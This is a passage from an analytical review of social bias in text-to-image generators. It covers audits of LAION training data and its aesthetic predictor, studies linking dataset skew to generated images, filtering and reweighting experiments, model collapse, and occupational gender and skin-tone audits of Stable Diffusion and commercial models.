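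They started with about 1.2 billion images that had English captions and a score of at least 4.5. Around 625,000 of these scored 6.5 or more, the usual cut-off for "high-quality" images in this field. To see which captions were over-represented at the top, the researchers calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(word and top) / (P(word) × P(top)) ]

Here P(word) is the share of all captions that contain a word, P(top) is the share of all images that reach 6.5, and P(word and top) is the share for which both are true. If a word is as common among the top images as among the rest, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if the word is more common among the top images and negative if it is rarer.

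For example, about one image in 1,920 reaches 6.5. A word that appears in 1.92 million captions would, by chance, appear in about 1,000 captions of those images. If it appears in 2,000, its PMI is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and if it appears in 500, its PMI is about −0.69.

Of all the identity words tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI, and they appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims appeared in the top captions less often than chance would predict, while words for Christians, Hindus and Buddhists appeared more often. "Transgender" appeared in nine of the top captions, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none.

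Captions mention women far more often than transgender people to begin with, so the gap between 15,706 and nine does not measure the predictor's bias. PMI corrects for this difference but is unreliable when counts are small. Three more captions with "transgender" would have raised that word's PMI by about 0.29. "White" and the various forms of "Latino" have the same PMI, −0.95, but the first figure is based on 9,617 captions and the second on 26. "White" may also refer mostly to clothes, as it did in CommonPool. The low scores for LGBTQ+ words are more convincing because CLIP filtering disadvantaged similar captions in the other audit. A dataset put through both filters could lose such images at each stage.

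Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. The results for some of the museum's departments were:

| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 483 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 1,240 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 474 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 12 |
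| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 7 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these scores, a judgement of all art by white, western tastes. The high scorers included 35 European paintings and no Islamic art, which seems to support this view. But European sculpture and decorative art did almost as badly as Islamic art at the higher threshold and worse at the lower one, and no Greek or Roman work reached 6.5. The predictor may largely be separating flat pictures from photographs of objects, which the researchers accept as a partial explanation. Of the 177 high scorers, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints; 55 of the 177 were by Hokusai or Hiroshige. Comparing Persian miniatures with European paintings of the same period would test cultural bias better.

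The evidence for a preference for realism is stronger. In WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly western works, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. All three were European painters, so culture and medium explain much less of the difference.

Taylor and colleagues also find a "male gaze", citing how often the top captions mention women. Their finding that only three of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings reached a score of 6.5 complicates this reading. The captions show that the predictor favours pictures labelled as showing women, but not how those women are depicted.

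### Whose ratings trained the predictor

To trace the predictor's origins, Taylor and colleagues read code, documentation and a blog post, and watched an unlisted video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann. Schuhmann had built the predictor alone. It is a small network that takes CLIP's description of an image and estimates a score, and he trained it on images from three sources:

| Source | Images | Who gave the ratings | Average ratings per image |
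|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002 to 2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

About 60% of the training images are contest photographs, which may explain the preference for realism. In the second source, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, the participants were largely western and their taste leaned towards the "nerdy" and the "esoteric". Training used each image's average score, so a picture rated only once could count as much as a photograph with 200 votes.

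The scores don't all measure the same thing either. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, while the other volunteers rated each picture by itself. In the contest, photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Averaging the scores also hides disagreement, which in the contest was greatest over unconventional photographs.

Schuhmann said that he chose the network by "visual inspection" and the mixture of sources by his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that the predictor reflects the taste of one white, western man. That is too strong, because most of the images came with votes from many contest members, but he did decide whose votes to include and which version looked best. He also invited others to improve the predictor. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor. Companies have used the predictor to select their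 own training data, and researchers use it to score generated images. A developer who uses it for both will get high scores for reproducing the preferences built into it.

### Undisclosed datasets

A dataset audit alone cannot show what a model learned, because that also depends on which images the developer used, how often each one appeared in training and what happened after training. Finding out requires comparing the dataset with the model's output, for instance by labelling the people in LAION-400M and checking the labels against generated pictures.

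We also learn little from the audits about the datasets behind today's leading products. Fortune (2023) noted that Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, so other collections might contain the same material. Thiel suspected that they did, to varying degrees, and said he could investigate Stable Diffusion only because its makers had been open about their sources. LAION's openness led to bad publicity and the withdrawal of its main product, while companies that had published nothing faced no comparable audit.

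Developers have since become more guarded about their training data. The 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such secrecy makes it hard to tell how far current generators still depend on LAION. Academic researchers still openly use the cleaned version of LAION. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) builds a new training set from it.

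The EU and California now require some disclosure of training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models, which include large text-to-image models under the European Commission's guidelines, to publish a summary of their training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, companies must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most heavily. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned them.

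Neither law requires a company to release the data. A summary could show that a generator was trained on LAION-5B, which outsiders have already examined. If the generator was trained on a private collection, the summary might confirm that the collection contains personal information, but an auditor could not determine how many passports it includes.

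## Studies that link training data to what models generate

Most researchers who compare a dataset with a model's output have used early versions of Stable Diffusion, because outsiders can inspect both the model and much of its training data. Some compare the existing data with the images the model generates. Others change the data, retrain the model and see how the images change, which gives better evidence about cause.

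### Who appears in LAION-400M, and in what company

The largest of these comparisons, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), covers almost all of LAION-400M. It uses a copy collected in September 2022, which still had about 376 million of the original images. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels because software could not classify gender reliably at that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

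Because 200 million boxes are too many to label by hand, the researchers had three language models that accept images label a sample of 3 million. Each model labelled every box in the sample "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes that all three models had labelled the same way (or two of the three, for some "mixed" boxes) and ran it on all 200 million. They did much the same for seven categories of race or ethnicity, but looked for the training examples among images whose captions mentioned related countries and terms.

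Two people then labelled 648 of the images to check the results. They never found a man labelled as a woman or the reverse, although the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden. Race and ethnicity were harder to label. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier and the people scored 0.64, and the two people scored 0.65 with each other. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a second person, but neither is very reliable. The classifier also labelled more than half of the detections "unclear".

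About 42% of the detections were men and 35% were women. White was the largest category, at about 28%, roughly four times the size of the next largest, Black.

The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men's share of the matching images was 57% higher than their usual share. The increase was 51% for people labelled Black and 206% for people labelled Middle Eastern, or about three times their usual share. The White and East Asian shares both fell by 22%. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men were negative in tone, compared with 21% for women. The figure for people labelled Middle Eastern was 40%, the highest of any ethnic group.

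A caption that contains a crime word does not necessarily describe the person pictured as a criminal, since the photograph may show a victim, a lawyer or an actor. The Middle Eastern figure calls for particular caution because the human labellers often disagreed about that category and the classifier had learned it from captions that mentioned certain countries. If many of those captions came from war reporting, the classifier may treat a uniform or a ruined street as a sign of ethnicity, which would inflate the association with crime. But the effect would have to be large to explain a threefold share. A generator trained on these image-caption pairs also links the crime words to the faces, whatever the caption writers meant.

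### What a linear fit can explain

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues tested how well the data predict a model's behaviour. They mainly used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", that occur at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that show only women or only men and calculated the share showing women. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per word, and calculated the share of women in the generated images.

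A linear fit draws the straight line that best predicts the second number from the first:

predicted share in output = a + b × share in data

The usual measure of its success is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

R² is 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average for every word, and 1 if it predicts every word exactly. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the researchers measured whether each word matched pictures of women or of men more closely, and R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the pictures used. They summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60 to 70% of gender bias.

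This does not mean that the data cause 60 to 70% of stereotyped pictures, because R² measures how closely the words fit a straight line, not how large the skew is. Suppose women make up 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the training images for five jobs, and 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the generated ones. The line fits perfectly and R² is 1, although the model has doubled each job's distance from an even split. For the same reason, the remaining 30 to 40% does not measure what the model adds. It includes indirect associations between words, curved relationships that a straight line misses, and errors in the labels.

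The fit is not a causal estimate either, because nobody changed the data to see whether the images changed. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, though the researchers expect the two to be similar. Another large collection of web photographs might predict the output nearly as well, since sailors are mostly men there too. OpenAI trained Stable Diffusion's text encoder on data it has not published, and the encoder may have introduced the same stereotypes. The labels may also share errors, since one of the models used to label the dataset also labelled the generated images.

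Even so, models are trained to reproduce regularities in their data, so if the data were the main source of the skew, the correlation should be strong. The result is good evidence for that explanation of the gender skew. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

### The amplification paradox

Whether a model exaggerates the skew in its data is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on which captions the researcher uses for comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. They defined amplification for each as

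A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. In their example, women make up 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. This gives 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points of amplification.

Among the training images of engineers, 40% show women when the caption gives the person's gender and 10% do when it does not, the same share as in the generated images. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that do not give gender, so the model has reproduced the pattern it learned for that kind of wording.

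People mention gender more often when it surprises them. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of female mechanics and 300 of male ones. At those rates, the captions would omit gender for 32 of the women and 210 of the men, so women would make up 25% of all the mechanics but only 13% of those described just as "a mechanic".

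Seshadri and colleagues repeated their measurement with training captions that were progressively closer to the prompts. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same captions, without those that state gender | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
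| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| The random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears by the fourth row, and gender words are only part of the reason. Captions about a "president" may refer to the head of a company, a club or a basketball team's operations, while the model draws the leader of a country, usually the United States.

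The last figure understates amplification because more than half of the captions state the person's gender, and a model that follows such a prompt will match the data almost automatically. For captions that do not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. For the portrait photograph prompts, matching the captions reduced amplification only from 17.57 to 8.72 points, so much of it remained unexplained. All these averages exclude occupations whose skew changed direction between the data and the output.

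These findings change where a developer should look for a remedy, although they do not help the user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. If the model mostly follows its captions, adding photographs of female engineers will do less than expected when every new caption says "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts that people type. Developers including Google now add machine-written captions to their data. This could reduce the problem, or preserve it if the captioning model also mentions gender only when it is unexpected.

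### One trained model, several levels of bias

Some of the unexplained skew may arise after training, when the model generates images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings that trained models use to turn noise into a picture.

The researchers began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where they could control the skew exactly. In one dataset, 90% of the images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. When the trained model removed the noise in a few steps, the matching colour appeared in less than 90% of its images, and with many steps it appeared in more than 90%. In other tests, stronger guidance also increased the skew. Whether this model amplifies bias therefore depends on the settings used to generate the images.

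With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men varied from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. The share of women therefore ranged from about one picture in 20 to one in 77, with no change in the data or the trained model. Image quality stopped improving while the skew was still growing, so a developer could choose fewer steps with little loss of quality. Developers choose this setting when they integrate the model into a product. Changing it made the existing skew worse or slightly better, but even the best result was 95% men.

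### A safety filter that removed women

The clearest evidence that training data can cause bias comes from an experiment in which OpenAI changed the data. While preparing DALL·E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator called GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the same dataset without images that classifiers had marked as violent or sexual. As intended, the filtered model produced less explicit content. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* also reports a side effect of the filtering. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

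To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. It had also set the filter to catch as many violating images as possible, so most of the images removed, which made up about 5% of the whole dataset, broke no rule.

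The two models differed only in their data, so this experiment, unlike the linear fit, supports a causal conclusion about what the filter did to this model. It does not show how much of the original tendency to depict CEOs as men came from the data, although OpenAI expected that most of it did.

### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which of the two an image came from. The weight of each image is then

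weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The filter has made images of that kind a quarter as common as they should be, so each one that remains counts four times.

In a hypothetical example, a filter removes 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men from a dataset with 500 of each.

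| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 500 | 500 |
| After the filter | 400 | 475 |
| Share before | 50% | 50% |
| Share after | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Weight (share before ÷ share after) | 1.094 | 0.921 |
| Weighted total | 437.5 | 437.5 |

Because the classifier trains on equal numbers from each set, the ratio of its two probabilities equals the ratio of the two shares. The weights restore the balance, and so would counting each woman 1.1875 times and each man once, because only the ratio between the weights matters.

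The method depends on a classifier that is not too accurate. If the classifier could recognise exactly which images pass the filter, it would give all 875 of them the same weight, 0.875, since each is one of 1,000 images in the original set and one of 875 in the filtered set. The imbalance would then remain. OpenAI therefore used a deliberately simple classifier that picks up broad kinds of image and not the details of the filter.

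After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, and a retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data on the prompts where OpenAI had seen a problem. OpenAI aimed only to undo the change that filtering had caused. Reweighting returns a dataset to its earlier proportions, so if women had been 30% of the pictures before filtering, they would be 30% again. It also cannot restore lost variety. In the example, the 100 removed pictures of women are still missing, and the other 400 are given more weight to make up for them.

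For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. However, a looser filter could also let more sexualised pictures of women into the data. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, and the problem was most noticeable with women. Looser filtering may have contributed, but DALL·E 3 differed from OpenAI's previous model in too many ways to tell.

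### Removing images of children

A more drastic filter removes a whole subject. A model may combine subjects that it learned separately, as the Stanford researchers who examined LAION-5B warned. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data protects against the generation of such material. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, using a harmless subject in place of the illegal one.

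Even identifying which images contained children was difficult. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods. On one set of 10,000 images, the best method found about 94% of the images that contained a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged images had no child in them. In a dataset with billions of images, missing 6% of the images that contain children would mean missing millions.

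The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection in closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. It gives none in open-weight models, because people can alter them to restore what the developers left out. They found the same for open-weight models in a test designed to imitate perfect filtering, so better detection alone would not solve the problem. Closed products usually have other safeguards, and the study did not measure how much filtering adds to them.

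Filtering also had unwanted effects on legitimate images. One filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds. Filtered models generated mothers who looked older, and one generated women and mothers more often in the style of a painting. A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these effects but introduced others.

The researchers accept that the substitute subject is a limitation, since a model's ability to draw it may differ from its ability to produce abuse images. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones. A larger dataset would probably retain enough pictures of playgrounds for a model to learn what they look like, but it would also contain more undetected pictures of children, so the researchers expect the protection to be even weaker.

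### Training on generated images

People now publish so many generated images that any new scrape of the web will collect some of them. A skewed model could then skew later models trained on its images. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, imitated this process with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They retrained it on 900 faces, 30 from each of 30 combinations of gender, race and age, used the retrained model to generate new faces, and repeated the cycle five times.

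When all 900 faces were generated ones, quality improved slightly in the first round and then fell sharply. By the fifth round the faces were badly distorted and looked much alike. The same happened with mixtures of real and generated faces, even when only 30 of the 900 were generated. Retraining on real faces alone caused no damage, so the small size of the dataset cannot explain the result by itself. Neither removing the worst pictures in each round nor correcting their colours helped. The damage also spread to unrelated prompts, such as a football team grilling hamburgers. Five further rounds on real faces repaired much of it, but some faces remained distorted.

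Bohacek and Farid retrained one model repeatedly on a few hundred faces, which does not establish that a new commercial model will collapse if 3% of its data are generated. Developers train on enormous and varied collections, and they can remove generated images from them, as Google did for Imagen 3. The more relevant finding here is that the faces became less diverse even though the 30 groups were equal in size at the start.

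However, a larger share of generated images in training data can increase some social biases and reduce others. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the photographs in a dataset of 2.8 million with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They trained CLIP-style models on each mixture and compared, among other things, how well the models found pictures of different groups. The gap between age groups widened and a gap between men and women narrowed. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same in one test, and half of the tests showed no clear trend.

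One likely reason is that the original photographs were about as skewed as their replacements. In a labelled part of the dataset, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Another likely reason is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, so a model could not learn much about gender from them. This effect will disappear as generators improve. Chen and colleagues made only one replacement and did not train an image generator, so their results do not rule out bias building up gradually over several generations of models.

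*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback loop and finds that the way prompts or labels steer a model affects how fast it collapses and what the collapse looks like. It also describes an earlier experiment on human movement in which a correction step prevented collapse even when all the data were synthetic. That correction relied on a physics simulator, and no comparable simulator exists for checking whether generated images of doctors are suitably varied.

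A skew can also grow without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model described an image, another drew a new image from the description, and the cycle repeated. The people in the images were increasingly shown as younger and female. This shift comes from connecting two finished models, so it is an integration problem that a dataset audit would not predict.

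### Copies of training images

Models sometimes reproduce images from their training data. This matters most for the private documents and photographs that auditors have found in web datasets, because a copy could expose them to people who have never seen the datasets.

OpenAI checked for copying before releasing DALL·E 2. It generated images from 50,000 training captions, ranked them by similarity to the original pictures and inspected the closest matches. A few hundred, less than 1% of the images generated, were true copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the dataset. A drawing of a clock, for example, might appear many times with the hands in different positions.

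OpenAI therefore grouped similar images and kept one from each group. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, yet human raters slightly preferred the new model's images. When OpenAI repeated the test, it found no copies, even after comparing each generated image with the entire training set.

The two models differed only in whether their training data contained the duplicates, so the result is strong evidence that repetition was the main cause of copying. It is weaker evidence that copying had stopped. If the 50,000 captions were a random sample, finding no copies is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.006%, or 6,000 captions in every 100 million. Repetition also exposes some people more than others, because the model is more likely to reproduce a photograph that many websites have reposted than one posted once.

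Training models on generated images can lead them to copy their training data, even when it contains no exact duplicates. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models, each only on images generated by the previous one. After every round, they measured the average distance between a generated image and the nearest image in the model's training set, where a low average means copying. The first models made new images, but within several rounds later models could only reproduce their training images. Starting with more images delayed this change, and when the starting set had just 1,024 images, even the first model copied.

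Each round had the same number of images, but the images became more alike and formed tight clusters. The variety of the training set correlated closely with the model's ability to make new images (0.91, where 1 is perfect), and choosing a more varied set for each round slowed the decline. After the first round, the images the model copied were themselves generated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a model would reproduce a real person's photograph. It does suggest that a developer who checks only for duplicates could fail to notice that a dataset has become too uniform in other ways.

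## Audits of the images that models produce

Anyone who can use a generator can audit its images, even if the company keeps its training data secret. An auditor typically writes underspecified prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and generates many images from each. Software or human raters then label the people in the images, and the auditor compares the totals with a baseline, such as an even split between men and women or the share of women among real surgeons.

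Recent audits still cite two papers from 2023. Federico Bianchi and colleagues compared the people in generated pictures of various occupations with US labour statistics. They concluded that models such as Stable Diffusion amplify occupational stereotypes, according to Ding, Bent and Wendell's *GLEaN* (2026). Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images, as Gupta and Brown recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Developers have released several generations of models since then, so later audits have mainly examined whether the images have changed.

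### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (known as SDXL) and 3 Medium on 20 occupations, ten historically dominated by men and ten by women. They used five wordings for each occupation, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per wording:

4 models × 20 occupations × 5 wordings × 20 images = 8,000 images

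A program called DeepFace labelled the person in each image as a man or a woman, and 76.4% were labelled as men. Depending on the model, 97% to 100% of the programmers were men. Men also appeared in 57.6% of the 4,000 images for the historically female occupations, which would be unexpected if the models simply exaggerated stereotypes.

An overall figure like 76.4% depends on which occupations the auditor picks, and a list full of building trades would give a higher one. The choice of occupations doesn't explain the result here, because women in the United States hold an average of about 50% of the jobs across the 20 occupations, with each occupation counted equally.

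| Model | Men in images | Average distance from an even split, in points | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

The share of men in the images rose until SDXL and then fell. Nearly all of the fall was in historically female occupations, where the share dropped from 65.5% with SDXL to 45.2% with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In historically male occupations, it dropped only from about 96.5% to 95%, as inferred from the same figures.

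Whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is fairer than version 1.5 depends on the standard of comparison. It underrepresents women less relative to their share of the workforce, but it is no closer to an even split between women and men. It generates more images of women in jobs that women mostly do, and in some of those jobs women went from a minority of the images to a large majority.

White people made up 59.1% of the images, and their share rose from 56.7% in the oldest model to 62.0% in the newest. Gupta and Brown did not compare these figures with white people's share of the workforce.

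Ding and colleagues looked for links between skin tone and social roles in SDXL. They generated many portraits for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", aligned the faces, and took the median colour at each pixel to make one composite face per prompt. The composites for criminal and marginalised roles had darker skin than the others, and those for white-collar roles had lighter skin. Software labelled only six of the 40 composites as women. That count is hard to compare with a percentage of individual portraits, because a prompt that produces 60% men can have a composite that looks entirely male.

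### Parity or the workforce

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew men in 98% of its pictures of pilots. About 9% of US pilots are women, so the 2% in the images is 48 points from an even split but only 7 points from the workforce. For other occupations the choice of baseline has the opposite effect:

| Occupation and model | Women in images | Women in US workforce | Points from an even split | Points from the workforce |
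|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2% | 9% | 48 | 7 |
| Construction worker, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 4% | 50 | 4 |
| Nurse, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 58% | 87% | 8 | 29 |
| Teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 17% | 74% | 33 | 57 |
| Hair stylist, SDXL | 31% | 92% | 19 | 61 |

The images of pilots are among the furthest from an even split, but they nearly match the workforce. The images of nurses are close to an even split, and those of hair stylists are very far from matching the workforce.

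The argument for an even split, or parity, is that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion. A careers leaflet is meant to show who can become a pilot, but a generator that copies the current proportions will almost always illustrate it with a man. Parity also needs no national statistics, which suits a product used worldwide. But it counts accurate pictures as errors. A set of pictures in which half the builders were women would score perfectly but mislead anyone who took it as a record of building sites.

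Comparing generated images with workforce data separates the imbalance a model adds from the imbalance that already exists in society. If women make up 9% of real pilots and 9% of generated ones, the model hasn't made the imbalance worse. A claim that a model "amplifies" a stereotype needs this kind of baseline, because a comparison with an even 50% split can't show amplification.

Auditors who choose this baseline must still decide which job categories and which country's workforce to use. Gupta and Brown's figure of 46% women for "cleaner" averages two official categories, janitors at about 29% and housekeeping cleaners at about 89%. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), an audit of five generators in English and German, compared the images with German employment statistics and found no amplification of gender skew. The researchers note that an earlier study found more bias in generated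 images than in US labour statistics. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the country may not explain the disagreement. The German comparison also used broad sectors that matched the 151 occupations only roughly, and a sector average can hide large errors in opposite directions.

A third possible baseline is the training data, which Seshadri and colleagues used to test for amplification.

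I would not treat the 7-point gap for pilots as evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is nearly right, because women appear less than a quarter as often in its images as in the job. The three older models showed 80% to 88% men, so they overrepresented female pilots, while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium underrepresents them. The size of the gap is also uncertain. With two women in 100 images, the model's true rate could be as high as about 7%, which would leave a shortfall of only 2 points.

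Some findings hold under any reasonable baseline. Women make up 48% of US scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in generated images, depending on the model. Even 18% is below women's share of physicists, which is about 20%.

Both baselines apply to large sets of images, but most users see only a few. If a model matched the US workforce exactly, 91 of every 100 people who asked for one picture of a pilot would still see a man.

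### Commercial models and the wording of prompts

A different kind of audit leaves out the occupation as well. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (the first Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, adding only the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt with each model. The shares of men, again according to DeepFace, were:

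| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The Google model drew women 93.7% of the time and the OpenAI model drew men 70.6% of the time. An auditor who pooled the two would report 61.5% women and miss that each model is heavily skewed. With OpenAI's model, changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt changed the people drawn from almost all men to mostly women, so an audit that used only one of these prompts could have found a skew toward either men or women.

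Gupta and Brown also report that wording matters, and that it matters more in newer models. Their evidence is weaker. The standard deviation of the share of men across their five wordings rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women:

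√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

The percentage of men also varies more by chance when it is near 50% than when it is near 100%, which could explain why the historically female occupations looked more sensitive to wording. Each of Balestri's percentages is based on 400 images, and the differences between them are far too large to be due to chance.

DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people generated by each of the two commercial models as white. It labelled none of the 1,600 people generated by Google's model as Black or Asian.

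Balestri measured skin tone separately, because a label such as "white" covers many complexions. His software adjusted each picture's contrast and used the brightest part of the background to correct for the colour of the light. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, found the main colours in the remaining skin, and matched them to standard scales. Depending on the prompt, OpenAI's model averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and Google's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1.

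Make-up may explain part of that difference. Google's model drew mostly women, often with blush or other warm colours on their cheeks, which the software counts as darker skin. Balestri acknowledges that his method can't distinguish make-up from skin tone. The very low numbers of Black and Asian people do not depend on this measurement.

Klassert and colleagues tested whether the language of a prompt changes who appears. They gave each generator prompts for 151 occupations and used software that sorts faces into four ethnic categories. The shares of white faces were:

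| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

A 97% white share leaves almost no room for the many Germans who are not white, even if a generator might reasonably treat a German prompt as a request for a scene in Germany. A user in Berlin who wants a picture of a Black accountant would have to ask for one explicitly in German, whereas an English prompt for an accountant would sometimes produce one. DALL·E 3's output changed little between the two languages, possibly because it rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English before generating images.

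The results for gender are harder to interpret. With German prompts, most sectors came closer to an even split between men and women, which Klassert and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias. But German job titles usually indicate gender, and the prompts included both masculine titles and feminine ones such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant). If the comparison included both, a model that followed the titles would bring every sector closer to an even split. With the ordinary masculine titles, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 produced images of men more than 80% of the time.

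There is little evidence on the default gender and skin tone of people in images from the newest commercial models. Gupta and Brown used GPT-image-1, OpenAI's 2025 model, to generate 20 images for each of five occupations. Their figures add up to 70 men in 100 images, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. All 20 construction workers were men, as were 16 of the 20 programmers. This suggests some improvement, but with 20 images per occupation, the margin of error for each occupation is about 20 percentage points.

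### Faces more attractive than photographs

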